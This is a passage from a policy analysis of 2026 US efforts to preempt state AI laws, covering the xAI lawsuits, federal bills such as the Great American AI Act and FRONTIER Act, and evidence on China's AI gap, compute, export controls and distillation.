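On 18 August, the day before a hearing in the Minnesota case, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which let it give its views without becoming a party. This was a smaller step than joining the Colorado case. The department argued that federal laws dealt with many of the same harms more narrowly, but it did not ask the judge to block the Minnesota law. One of those federal laws, the Take It Down Act, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, while the Minnesota law tries to stop the images from being made.

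This time the Justice Department made the race argument in its court filing. Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* quotes the department's warning that, with the country "in a race with adversaries for supremacy", states must not impose excessive measures that hinder its security. The department also warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold the industry back.

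It is hard to see how this law would help China. It restricts one use of image software, and xAI says it already forbids that use and has built "rigorous protections" against it. A supporter of the filing could answer that such large penalties might lead companies to block harmless image editing too, or to withdraw their tools from Minnesota. That would hurt users, but it would be much less serious than slowing the development of frontier models. The filing also fits poorly with David Sacks's promise, when Trump signed the order, that the administration would not push back on children's safety laws, although Minnesota's law protects adults too.

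Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, first on 31 July and again on 4 September, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, his main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. Frank thought that a company facing irreparable harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply".

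xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Courts normally do this only when an appeal has a reasonable chance, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case. But the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Nobody can tell from it whether the Justice Department's filing made any difference. The pause was the latest known step in the case, and Minnesota's own request to dismiss the lawsuit was still waiting for a decision.

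### What a court would do with the argument about China

If the government proved that a state law had delayed American AI models by three months and that Chinese developers had used the time to catch up, Congress would have a strong reason to override the law. A judge could not strike the law down on that proof alone, because a judge has to find a conflict with the Constitution, a federal statute or another federal rule that binds the states. How much the proof would help in court depends on the government's legal theory.

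It would help most with the theory about interstate commerce. The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, even on farms in other states. Producers complained that most of the cost fell outside California, which buys nearly all its pork from elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, and no justice accepted that a state law is invalid merely because it greatly affects businesses in other states.

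xAI's complaint that Colorado's law reached developers across the country therefore faces a serious obstacle. The company says the law directly regulates work done entirely outside Colorado, which would be a stronger point than the pork producers had. But it also says that Grok has many registered users in the state, and a state can usually regulate products sold to its own residents.

xAI's alternative is a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a state law that treats local and outside businesses alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices disagreed in the pork case about how to apply the test, but most of them kept it. A three-month delay would count as a burden here. It would count for just as much if China had no AI industry, though, because the test concerns trade among the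 states. The government would still need evidence of the delay itself.

The China argument might seem to fit better with the Supreme Court's foreign affairs cases. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised bidders for state contracts if they did business with Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the President flexible control over them, and the state law interfered with that policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe in the Nazi era. The President had agreed with Germany and other countries to settle claims on those policies in a different way.

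In both cases, the state was involving itself in foreign relations, and its law could interfere with an existing federal statute or international agreement. A Colorado rule about chatbots or job applicants is not aimed at China, and wanting American companies to win is not an international agreement. The theory would be much stronger if the United States and China agreed on how to test frontier models and a state imposed an incompatible requirement.

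In *United States v. Minnesota*, a May 2026 case about the state's climate litigation, the administration claimed that Minnesota was interfering with American foreign policy and violating the Commerce Clause. Against Colorado's AI law, it instead claimed a violation of equal protection.

Competition with China supports the free speech theory even less. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The Justice Department's comparison with narrower federal laws could help xAI on the second point, because it suggests that Minnesota had a less restrictive option. The passage about adversaries is no help to xAI on either point, because an unconstitutional limit on speech is invalid even if it does no harm to American competitiveness. Federal law does not displace a state law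 merely because the state law goes further, unless Congress meant the federal law to set an upper limit.

A court victory on free speech or equal protection grounds might also create a problem for supporters of a national standard, because both principles bind the federal government too. If the First Amendment stops Minnesota from banning nudification tools in this way, Congress could not pass the same ban nationwide. Courts could strike down particular rules on these grounds, but that would not be a reason to prefer one national rule to fifty state ones.

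The federal government can threaten to withhold grants from a state without proving that the state's law is invalid, but such threats have legal limits. A condition on federal money must be clear to states when they accept the money and related to the purpose of the funding, and it cannot put so much pressure on states that they have no real choice. Federal agencies also need authority from Congress to impose the condition.

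Rivalry with China could matter here if Congress created a grant for AI computing centres, for example, and offered it only to states that followed national rules. The link between the money and the condition would then be fairly direct, whereas it is much weaker for a programme that Congress created to connect homes to the internet.

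## The bills for a national standard, 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a federal AI law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* calls them a direct follow-up to the December 2025 order. The recommendations listed aims, and members of Congress still had to write a bill.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says Congress should stop states from regulating AI development, from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. The protection for developers could affect laws like Minnesota's, which makes companies liable for fake nude images that their users create.

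States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centres, and control of their own use of AI. The order had stated that the bill would spare child safety laws, but the recommendations are less clear. They would spare "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, so a law written only for AI companions might not qualify.

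The White House said that a patchwork of state laws would hurt "our national competitiveness" and that states should not act against the country's strategy for "global AI dominance", but it did not mention China. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, which supported the White House's recommendations, described the policy behind them as a way of "squaring off against China".

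The White House wanted to stop states from regulating AI development because, it argued, the work naturally crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. This is the coherence version of the argument, which holds that only the federal government has the intelligence and the powers for the job. But the White House's recommendations gave the federal government little of that job. They asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies understood frontier models and planned for the risks, and they opposed any new federal body to write AI rules. AI companies would have had to protect children, for example by checking users' ages, but not to test frontier models or report dangerous failures. If Congress had enacted only these recommendations, California and New York would probably have lost their frontier laws without a federal replacement, a result that would suit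 developers worried about delay but is hard to call national oversight.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, a text for comment that had not yet been introduced. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that Trahan acted because of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April that had unprecedented hacking abilities.

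The sponsors explained why they wanted one framework in a joint Bloomberg Government article, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough". They also wanted to spare companies from "dozens of different legal regimes". They warned that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests, but did not name China.

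Erin Houchin of Indiana, a Republican supporter of the draft bill, said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions China only once, in a part about technical standards. Under that part, the United States would form coalitions with friendly governments to promote its standards, and China could not join unless the US Trade Representative certified that China followed world trade rules.

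The framework from Reps. Obernolte and Trahan would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" (MLex, *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws*, 2026). Development means a developer's work on a model before deployment, including training it, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. For example, a state could not require companies to test their models before public release (Insurance Journal, 2026).

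Trahan's office sorted the main state laws in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026):

- The draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit bill, SB 315, by putting similar federal duties in their place.
- It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires hidden marks in AI-generated images, audio and video.
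- It would preserve state laws on how people sell and use AI systems, along with general laws on privacy, civil rights and employment, and claims over defective products.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. In practice, the two differ in what replaces the state law. A frontier developer would have federal duties in place of SB 53, but a small developer would no longer have to publish a summary of its training data, and the federal standards on marking AI content would be voluntary.

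Most of the new duties resemble California's, including the 15-day deadline for reporting a serious incident. They apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The main addition is an audit requirement. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Illinois's bill requires an annual audit, and the California and New York laws don't require any.

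A frontier developer would therefore face heavier duties under the national standard than under the state laws it replaces. If disclosure rules are enough to make the United States lose its lead, as the speed version of the argument holds, audits every six months would make the problem worse. The draft fits the coherence version better. It might also appeal to a company that expects California, New York and Illinois to keep adding to each other's requirements.

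### How much state law would survive

Trahan called the boundary a "red line". The federal government would cover the model itself, and states would keep full authority over deployment and use. Bullock doubted that courts would accept that boundary. He expected them to look at what a law does, not just how the state labels it, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. In that case, California had banned the sale of meat from mistreated pigs, and the Court treated the ban as a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state make.

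By the same reasoning, the draft would preempt a state ban on using models that were not trained in a certain way. Bullock thought it would almost certainly preempt Colorado's replacement law on automated decisions and Texas's main AI law, which among other things forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It was uncertain whether the draft would preempt state laws on children's chatbots. Those laws regulate the company that offers the chatbot, but the company might be able to comply only by changing how the model is trained.

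In Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan responded to such worries by acknowledging that the line was difficult to draw and asking critics to show her where the wording failed. She noted that the European Union also has separate rules for general-purpose models. She said the three-year limit was partly meant for correcting mistakes and would force Congress to return to the subject.

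The disagreement affects how much the draft would help small companies. If Trahan is right, a 20-person startup that sells a companion chatbot and a hiring tool would still have to follow nearly every state law that applies to it now. On Bullock's reading, the startup might not have to follow Colorado's law, but only because the draft would override more state law than its sponsors said. The sponsors can't easily promise small firms relief from the patchwork of state laws and also promise states that their laws on the use of AI will stand.

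### Objections and replies

A coalition of advocacy groups conceded that the draft had "some worthwhile provisions", such as transparency for the largest developers. But in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they wrote that Congress could pass those provisions separately and should not have to "buy them" with a ban on state regulation. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only in return for the strongest possible federal standard, and that preemption without a meaningful standard "is a moratorium". The groups' alternative would be better for anyone who wants both federal and state rules, but it is less clear that it could pass, since Obernolte was offering the federal duties in exchange for preemption.

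Consumer advocates objected that the draft left out harms people already suffer. In Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, the group's J.B. Branch listed discrimination in housing and employment, fraud, deepfakes and AI companions. He said the draft took away states' tools while Congress promised safeguards "eventually". On the sponsors' reading, this objection is overstated because most of those harms come from the use of AI, which states could still regulate. The objection is stronger if Bullock is right about the courts. In The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, a spokesperson for Obernolte said he wanted Congress to protect children through separate legislation.

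In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union said "Hard no" to the draft and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, signed a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute that asked for "a floor, not a ceiling", on the grounds that a fixed federal framework would soon be out of date. Trahan replied that Congress needed better data before it could reform the safety net. The draft would require employers to say in advance notices of mass layoffs when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate how many of the job losses it caused, but it would not protect the jobs.

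Safety groups liked the draft's subject more than its terms. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that it turned the current floor of state laws "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft does well by that test on existing frontier laws, which it largely copies and in places strengthens. It does worse on future laws, which Bullock considered more important. He expected the risks of AI to grow and states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029, which the draft would block. He therefore judged it harmful as written, though he called its federal framework the best yet proposed.

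House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. Its co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it did not "meet the enormity of the moment" (*House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). Lieu promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to Columbia Gorge News. Bullock asked which bill did meet the moment if this one didn't. The White House was an obstacle for the opposite reason, because it had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

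These critics questioned what the United States would get in exchange for giving up the state laws, but few disputed that it was competing with China.

### The offer of child safety laws

The White House was meanwhile pursuing a different deal in the Senate. Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 8 June that Marsha Blackburn, who had brought down the moratorium a year earlier, was negotiating a package that would preempt state AI laws and also protect children and creators. She had published a broad AI bill in March, two days before the White House released its recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird found that her bill mostly matched the recommendations but differed on copyright and developers' liability.

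The package had three main parts. The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from features such as endless scrolling. The NO FAKES Act covers deepfakes of people's voices and likenesses, and the App Store Accountability Act covers age checks. The package was close to what Blackburn had asked for in 2025.

The benefit to the White House was less certain. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, Blackburn's office described "subject-matter" preemption, which would bar states only from regulating the topics in the package. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which address catastrophic risk, would be unaffected because none of the three bills covers that subject. The institute urged the administration to reject the deal and warned that it might have to make more concessions, because child safety groups also wanted Josh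 Hawley's GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots.

By late June the proposed trade of children's protections for preemption of state laws was breaking down. House Republicans had produced a children's bill without the duty to take reasonable steps, and Blackburn said it would let large technology companies keep "putting profit before the safety of our children". Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that child safety groups were uncomfortable with preempting state laws and that White House factions disagreed over how broad the preemption should be. On 20 July Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz but did not endorse her package, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

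The trade was a way to win votes and had little to do with the pace of AI development. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes an unnamed conservative leader who called it the White House's "last shot" at winning over part of "the populist AI revolt". Narrow preemption would give companies one set of rules on children's safety and deepfakes, which could help a chatbot startup but would do almost nothing for a frontier developer competing with Chinese laboratories. Broad preemption would help the frontier developer more, but child safety groups were less likely to accept it.

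### Staff, money and enforcement

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares it with the two earlier proposals.

| Proposal | What states could not do | Federal duties on developers | Who would enforce them, and with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses of AI, or penalise developers for other people's unlawful conduct | Age checks and other protections for children; nothing on catastrophic risk | Existing agencies; no budget specified |
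| Great American AI Act, June | Specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits every six months | A federal AI centre with up to $100 million a year; federal and state attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Place new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, with no end date | Safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers | A new Commerce Department official with no budget specified; federal and state attorneys general |

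Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have written voluntary standards, tested frontier models and licensed the auditors. Its current budget is $15 million a year. Trahan told Hendrix that the centre had to be "the credible federal counterpart to the frontier labs" but lacked the resources. The draft would have authorised $100 million, which she called a tenfold increase, though it is closer to sevenfold. She said that she and Obernolte would still have to get Congress to provide the money. The centre could also have charged fees to auditors and large developers, and paid technical experts more than the normal government scale allows, to help it compete with AI companies for staff.

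Bullock's best argument for national oversight is that federal officials could enforce requirements more effectively than states can. Under Illinois's audit rules, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules that would prevent this, whereas a federal office could refuse or revoke an auditor's licence. He also noted that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan, and that the state has no realistic way to make the company add more detail. Federal officials could set a minimum standard for these plans. But he was unsure that the Commerce Department would use its powers well, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical about AI safety.

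The FRONTIER Act kept most of the duties but dropped most of the resources, and it does not mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers, yet the under secretary would have 180 days to write rules for safety plans and auditors. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and enforce the main duties, which would help if the federal office were weak, but they could not write any rules the office failed to produce.

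The bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's but has no time limit. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The text bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and a court might ask whether existing duties count as new. If they do, states would have to stop enforcing those laws at once, while developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety plans.

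The new bill protects state laws on children and on the use of AI more clearly than the draft did, so it would help small firms even less. Of the three proposals, only the White House's recommendations would plainly reduce the rules on a startup's hiring tool, because they would limit state burdens on the use of AI as well as its development.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does more for coherence by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even before its release, a power that no state has. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90, though the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The company could ask for a hearing and then go to court.

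The need for a procedure had become obvious on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. No state was involved in the removal of this leading American model, and export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals and were not designed for AI. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could protect developers from sudden and poorly explained delays, which preempting state law alone would not do.

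The bill was still waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

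## How far China is behind and what sets its pace

The China-competition argument includes the claims that Chinese developers are close enough to overtake American ones and that they gain whenever a rule delays their American rivals. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the first claim better than the second.

### The gap since DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI had previewed its first model of that kind about four months earlier. By February R1 had briefly matched the best American system, according to Business Today's (2026) summary of Stanford University's AI Index.

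China still trailed the United States after R1's success. Later in 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the best Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American models.

Researchers usually estimate the gap in months by giving many models the same tests, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

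The method leaves room for judgement because companies release models at irregular intervals. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in September, and American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model, which it slightly beats, but only five months behind the April model, which it has yet to match. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes both options but prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure how many months apart the lines are. In this example, the gap would be about seven months.

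Some sources report the gap as a percentage of a test score, which makes it sound much smaller. The Stanford report said the gap had "effectively closed", citing a lead of just 2.7 percent for Anthropic's best model in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures can't be compared with estimates in months, because a 3 percent lead could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how quickly scores on that test are rising.

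Weeks after Stanford's March figure, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On a broader ranking of text answers, K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less.

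The headline was too strong. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's hacking abilities the following week, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known weaknesses in the software Chrome uses to run web pages, the best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes ran only a few tests and called the results preliminary. Still, hacking has military uses, so this gap probably matters more than the gap in website design for the national security version of the argument.

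In the latest estimate, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months. They did so in internal discussions in October 2026, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information. The estimate is an informal judgement with no published method, but it roughly matches a finding from Epoch AI that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Epoch AI compared types of model rather than countries, but Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. CAISI (2026) thought that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

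All these figures compare models that outsiders can use or test, so they miss anything that a laboratory keeps to itself. They suggest that in late 2026 the United States leads by three to eight months, and by more in hacking. It could plausibly lose a lead of that size, which supports the first step of the China-competition argument. The estimate does not fit well with Trump's remark in December 2025 that the country was "winning by a lot".

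### Computing power

China is much further behind in computing power than in the quality of its models. Huawei runs one of the country's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

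Huawei does not publish the site's computing capacity, so researchers estimated it from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each roof and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings held, allowing four months between sale and installation. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Each 910C does about three quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Together, the two models are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

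The likely range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, by which time the largest American sites will have grown too. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China's main constraint is chip production. Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), because it makes fewer chips and each one is weaker. American export controls restrict China's access to the machines that make the most advanced chips and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A longer Epoch AI report estimates that Nvidia's lead in usable memory will shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in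 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine, which offsets much of China's progress. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Chinese companies have been using American chips and learning from American models, which partly explains how China's models can be only months behind even if the country has little computing power of its own.

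### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but until recently Chinese companies could legally rent the same chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a South China Morning Post story, estimates that China uses the equivalent of about a million H100s through such rentals in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

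BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says a federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 should prevent companies from getting around the limits on shipping chips by using them remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s or less than one percent of Horinger, and linked data centres are counted together.

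The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The full effect will therefore take time to appear and will depend on how many licences the government grants.

Chinese developers expect the federal rule to hurt them. Moonshot usually takes six months between major models, but it thinks losing all its overseas computing power could double that to a year or more, according to people who spoke to The Business Times for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Parekh writes that Moonshot used rented chips to train Kimi K3 and has since dropped a $150 million deal for more of them in Indonesia. These claims come from unnamed people in an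 industry that would like the rule softened, so they may be exaggerated. But if the Moonshot estimate is even half right, the rule could delay every major model from a leading Chinese developer by three months.

Washington has also loosened its controls at times. On 8 December 2025, the same day he called for "only One Rulebook" to protect the American lead, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would probably have helped Chinese developers far more than any state law would have. China's government then blocked imports of Nvidia chips and pressed companies to buy Chinese ones, and Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was halting sales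 to China. In early December Congress was considering tighter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends an American model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can cost much less than producing good answers independently. The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

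On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported. Two months later, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, which could make the chip controls less effective.

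Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible, so access to American models might be narrowing it by roughly three to six months.

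OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation much more strictly in September. According to Parekh, Chinese researchers say that the newest American models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards, The Business Times reported. The new chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Z.ai is still making progress, and has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

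Distillation complicates the third step of the China-competition argument, that what slows American developers helps China. If a Chinese company trains on answers from American models, a delay to the next American model also delays the company's next batch of training data. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's abilities into a homegrown part and a part obtained from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and similar routes. They favour slowing American development to leave more time for safety work, so they have a reason to stress the second part. The distinction is still useful, because only the homegrown part would continue at full speed while American companies waited.

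### Energy and the reach of state AI laws

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of power generation that could help the country narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets Huawei compensate for less efficient chips by running more of them, but it still has to make the chips. US developers, by contrast, can buy the best chips but may struggle to find enough power to run them. Altman made this point to senators in May 2025, when he ranked infrastructure ahead of light regulation.

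State AI laws have little effect on any of these factors. Colorado and California do not decide which chips Nvidia may export or how OpenAI detects suspicious accounts, and a chatbot law does not change Huawei's supply of memory chips.

California's SB 53 might slow China slightly, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for protecting their models against theft. But the law's $500 million revenue threshold favours some Chinese companies. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so it would be exempt from most of the duties. The exemption also covers small American developers, but not the leading American companies. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, it will pass the threshold in 2028. Even then, California might find it hard to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

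Laws on the use of AI treat Chinese and American models more equally. An employer in Colorado that screens applicants with a Chinese model has the same duties as one that uses an American model.

### China's own AI rules

Trump's suggestion in December 2025 that Chinese companies do not need approval is wrong for AI services that the Chinese public can use.

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that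 at least 90 percent of a sample of its model's answers are acceptable. It must also reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or harmful.

In practice, registration works as approval before release. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the regulator cleared it. That five-month wait is longer than any delay that supporters of preemption have attributed to a state law. The system was new then, and the regulator has since registered hundreds of services, so the wait is probably shorter now. But neither California nor New York has an official who can delay a chatbot's release by withholding approval.

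Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. California's SB 942 has a similar requirement for images, audio and video. In December 2025, China's regulator proposed rules that would require companion chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours. California requires a three-hour reminder only for users known to be minors.

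China has some local AI rules. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed AI laws in 2022, before the national rules on generative AI. Shanghai's law calls for a list of high-risk products and compliance reviews of those products, with lighter treatment for the rest. Shenzhen's law also sorts applications by risk, and lets companies try out low-risk products before any national standard exists. Provincial offices of the internet regulator handle some registrations, for example when a small company builds an app on a model that another company has already registered.

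These local laws are a poor comparison for the patchwork of US state laws. Both cities wrote them mainly to promote the industry by providing money, data and computing power, and Chinese local laws must not contradict national ones. If Shanghai's rules interfered with national policy, the central government could change them, whereas Trump has had to go to Congress and the courts. His remark that China has "one vote" is right in this respect.

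Supporters of preemption have a second good reply, which is that Chinese rules are stricter on paper than in practice. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that Beijing uses its AI rules partly to encourage the industry and is likely to enforce them leniently while it wants growth. Changes made while the 2023 measures were being drafted support her argument. The first version would have made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final version they have to take effective steps to improve it. The final version also exempts companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model as fast as its chips allow and deal with censorship requirements afterwards.

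That exemption makes Chinese rules lighter for frontier model development, where the race is closest. But American state laws are light there too. SB 53 requires documents and does not stop a developer from training a model.

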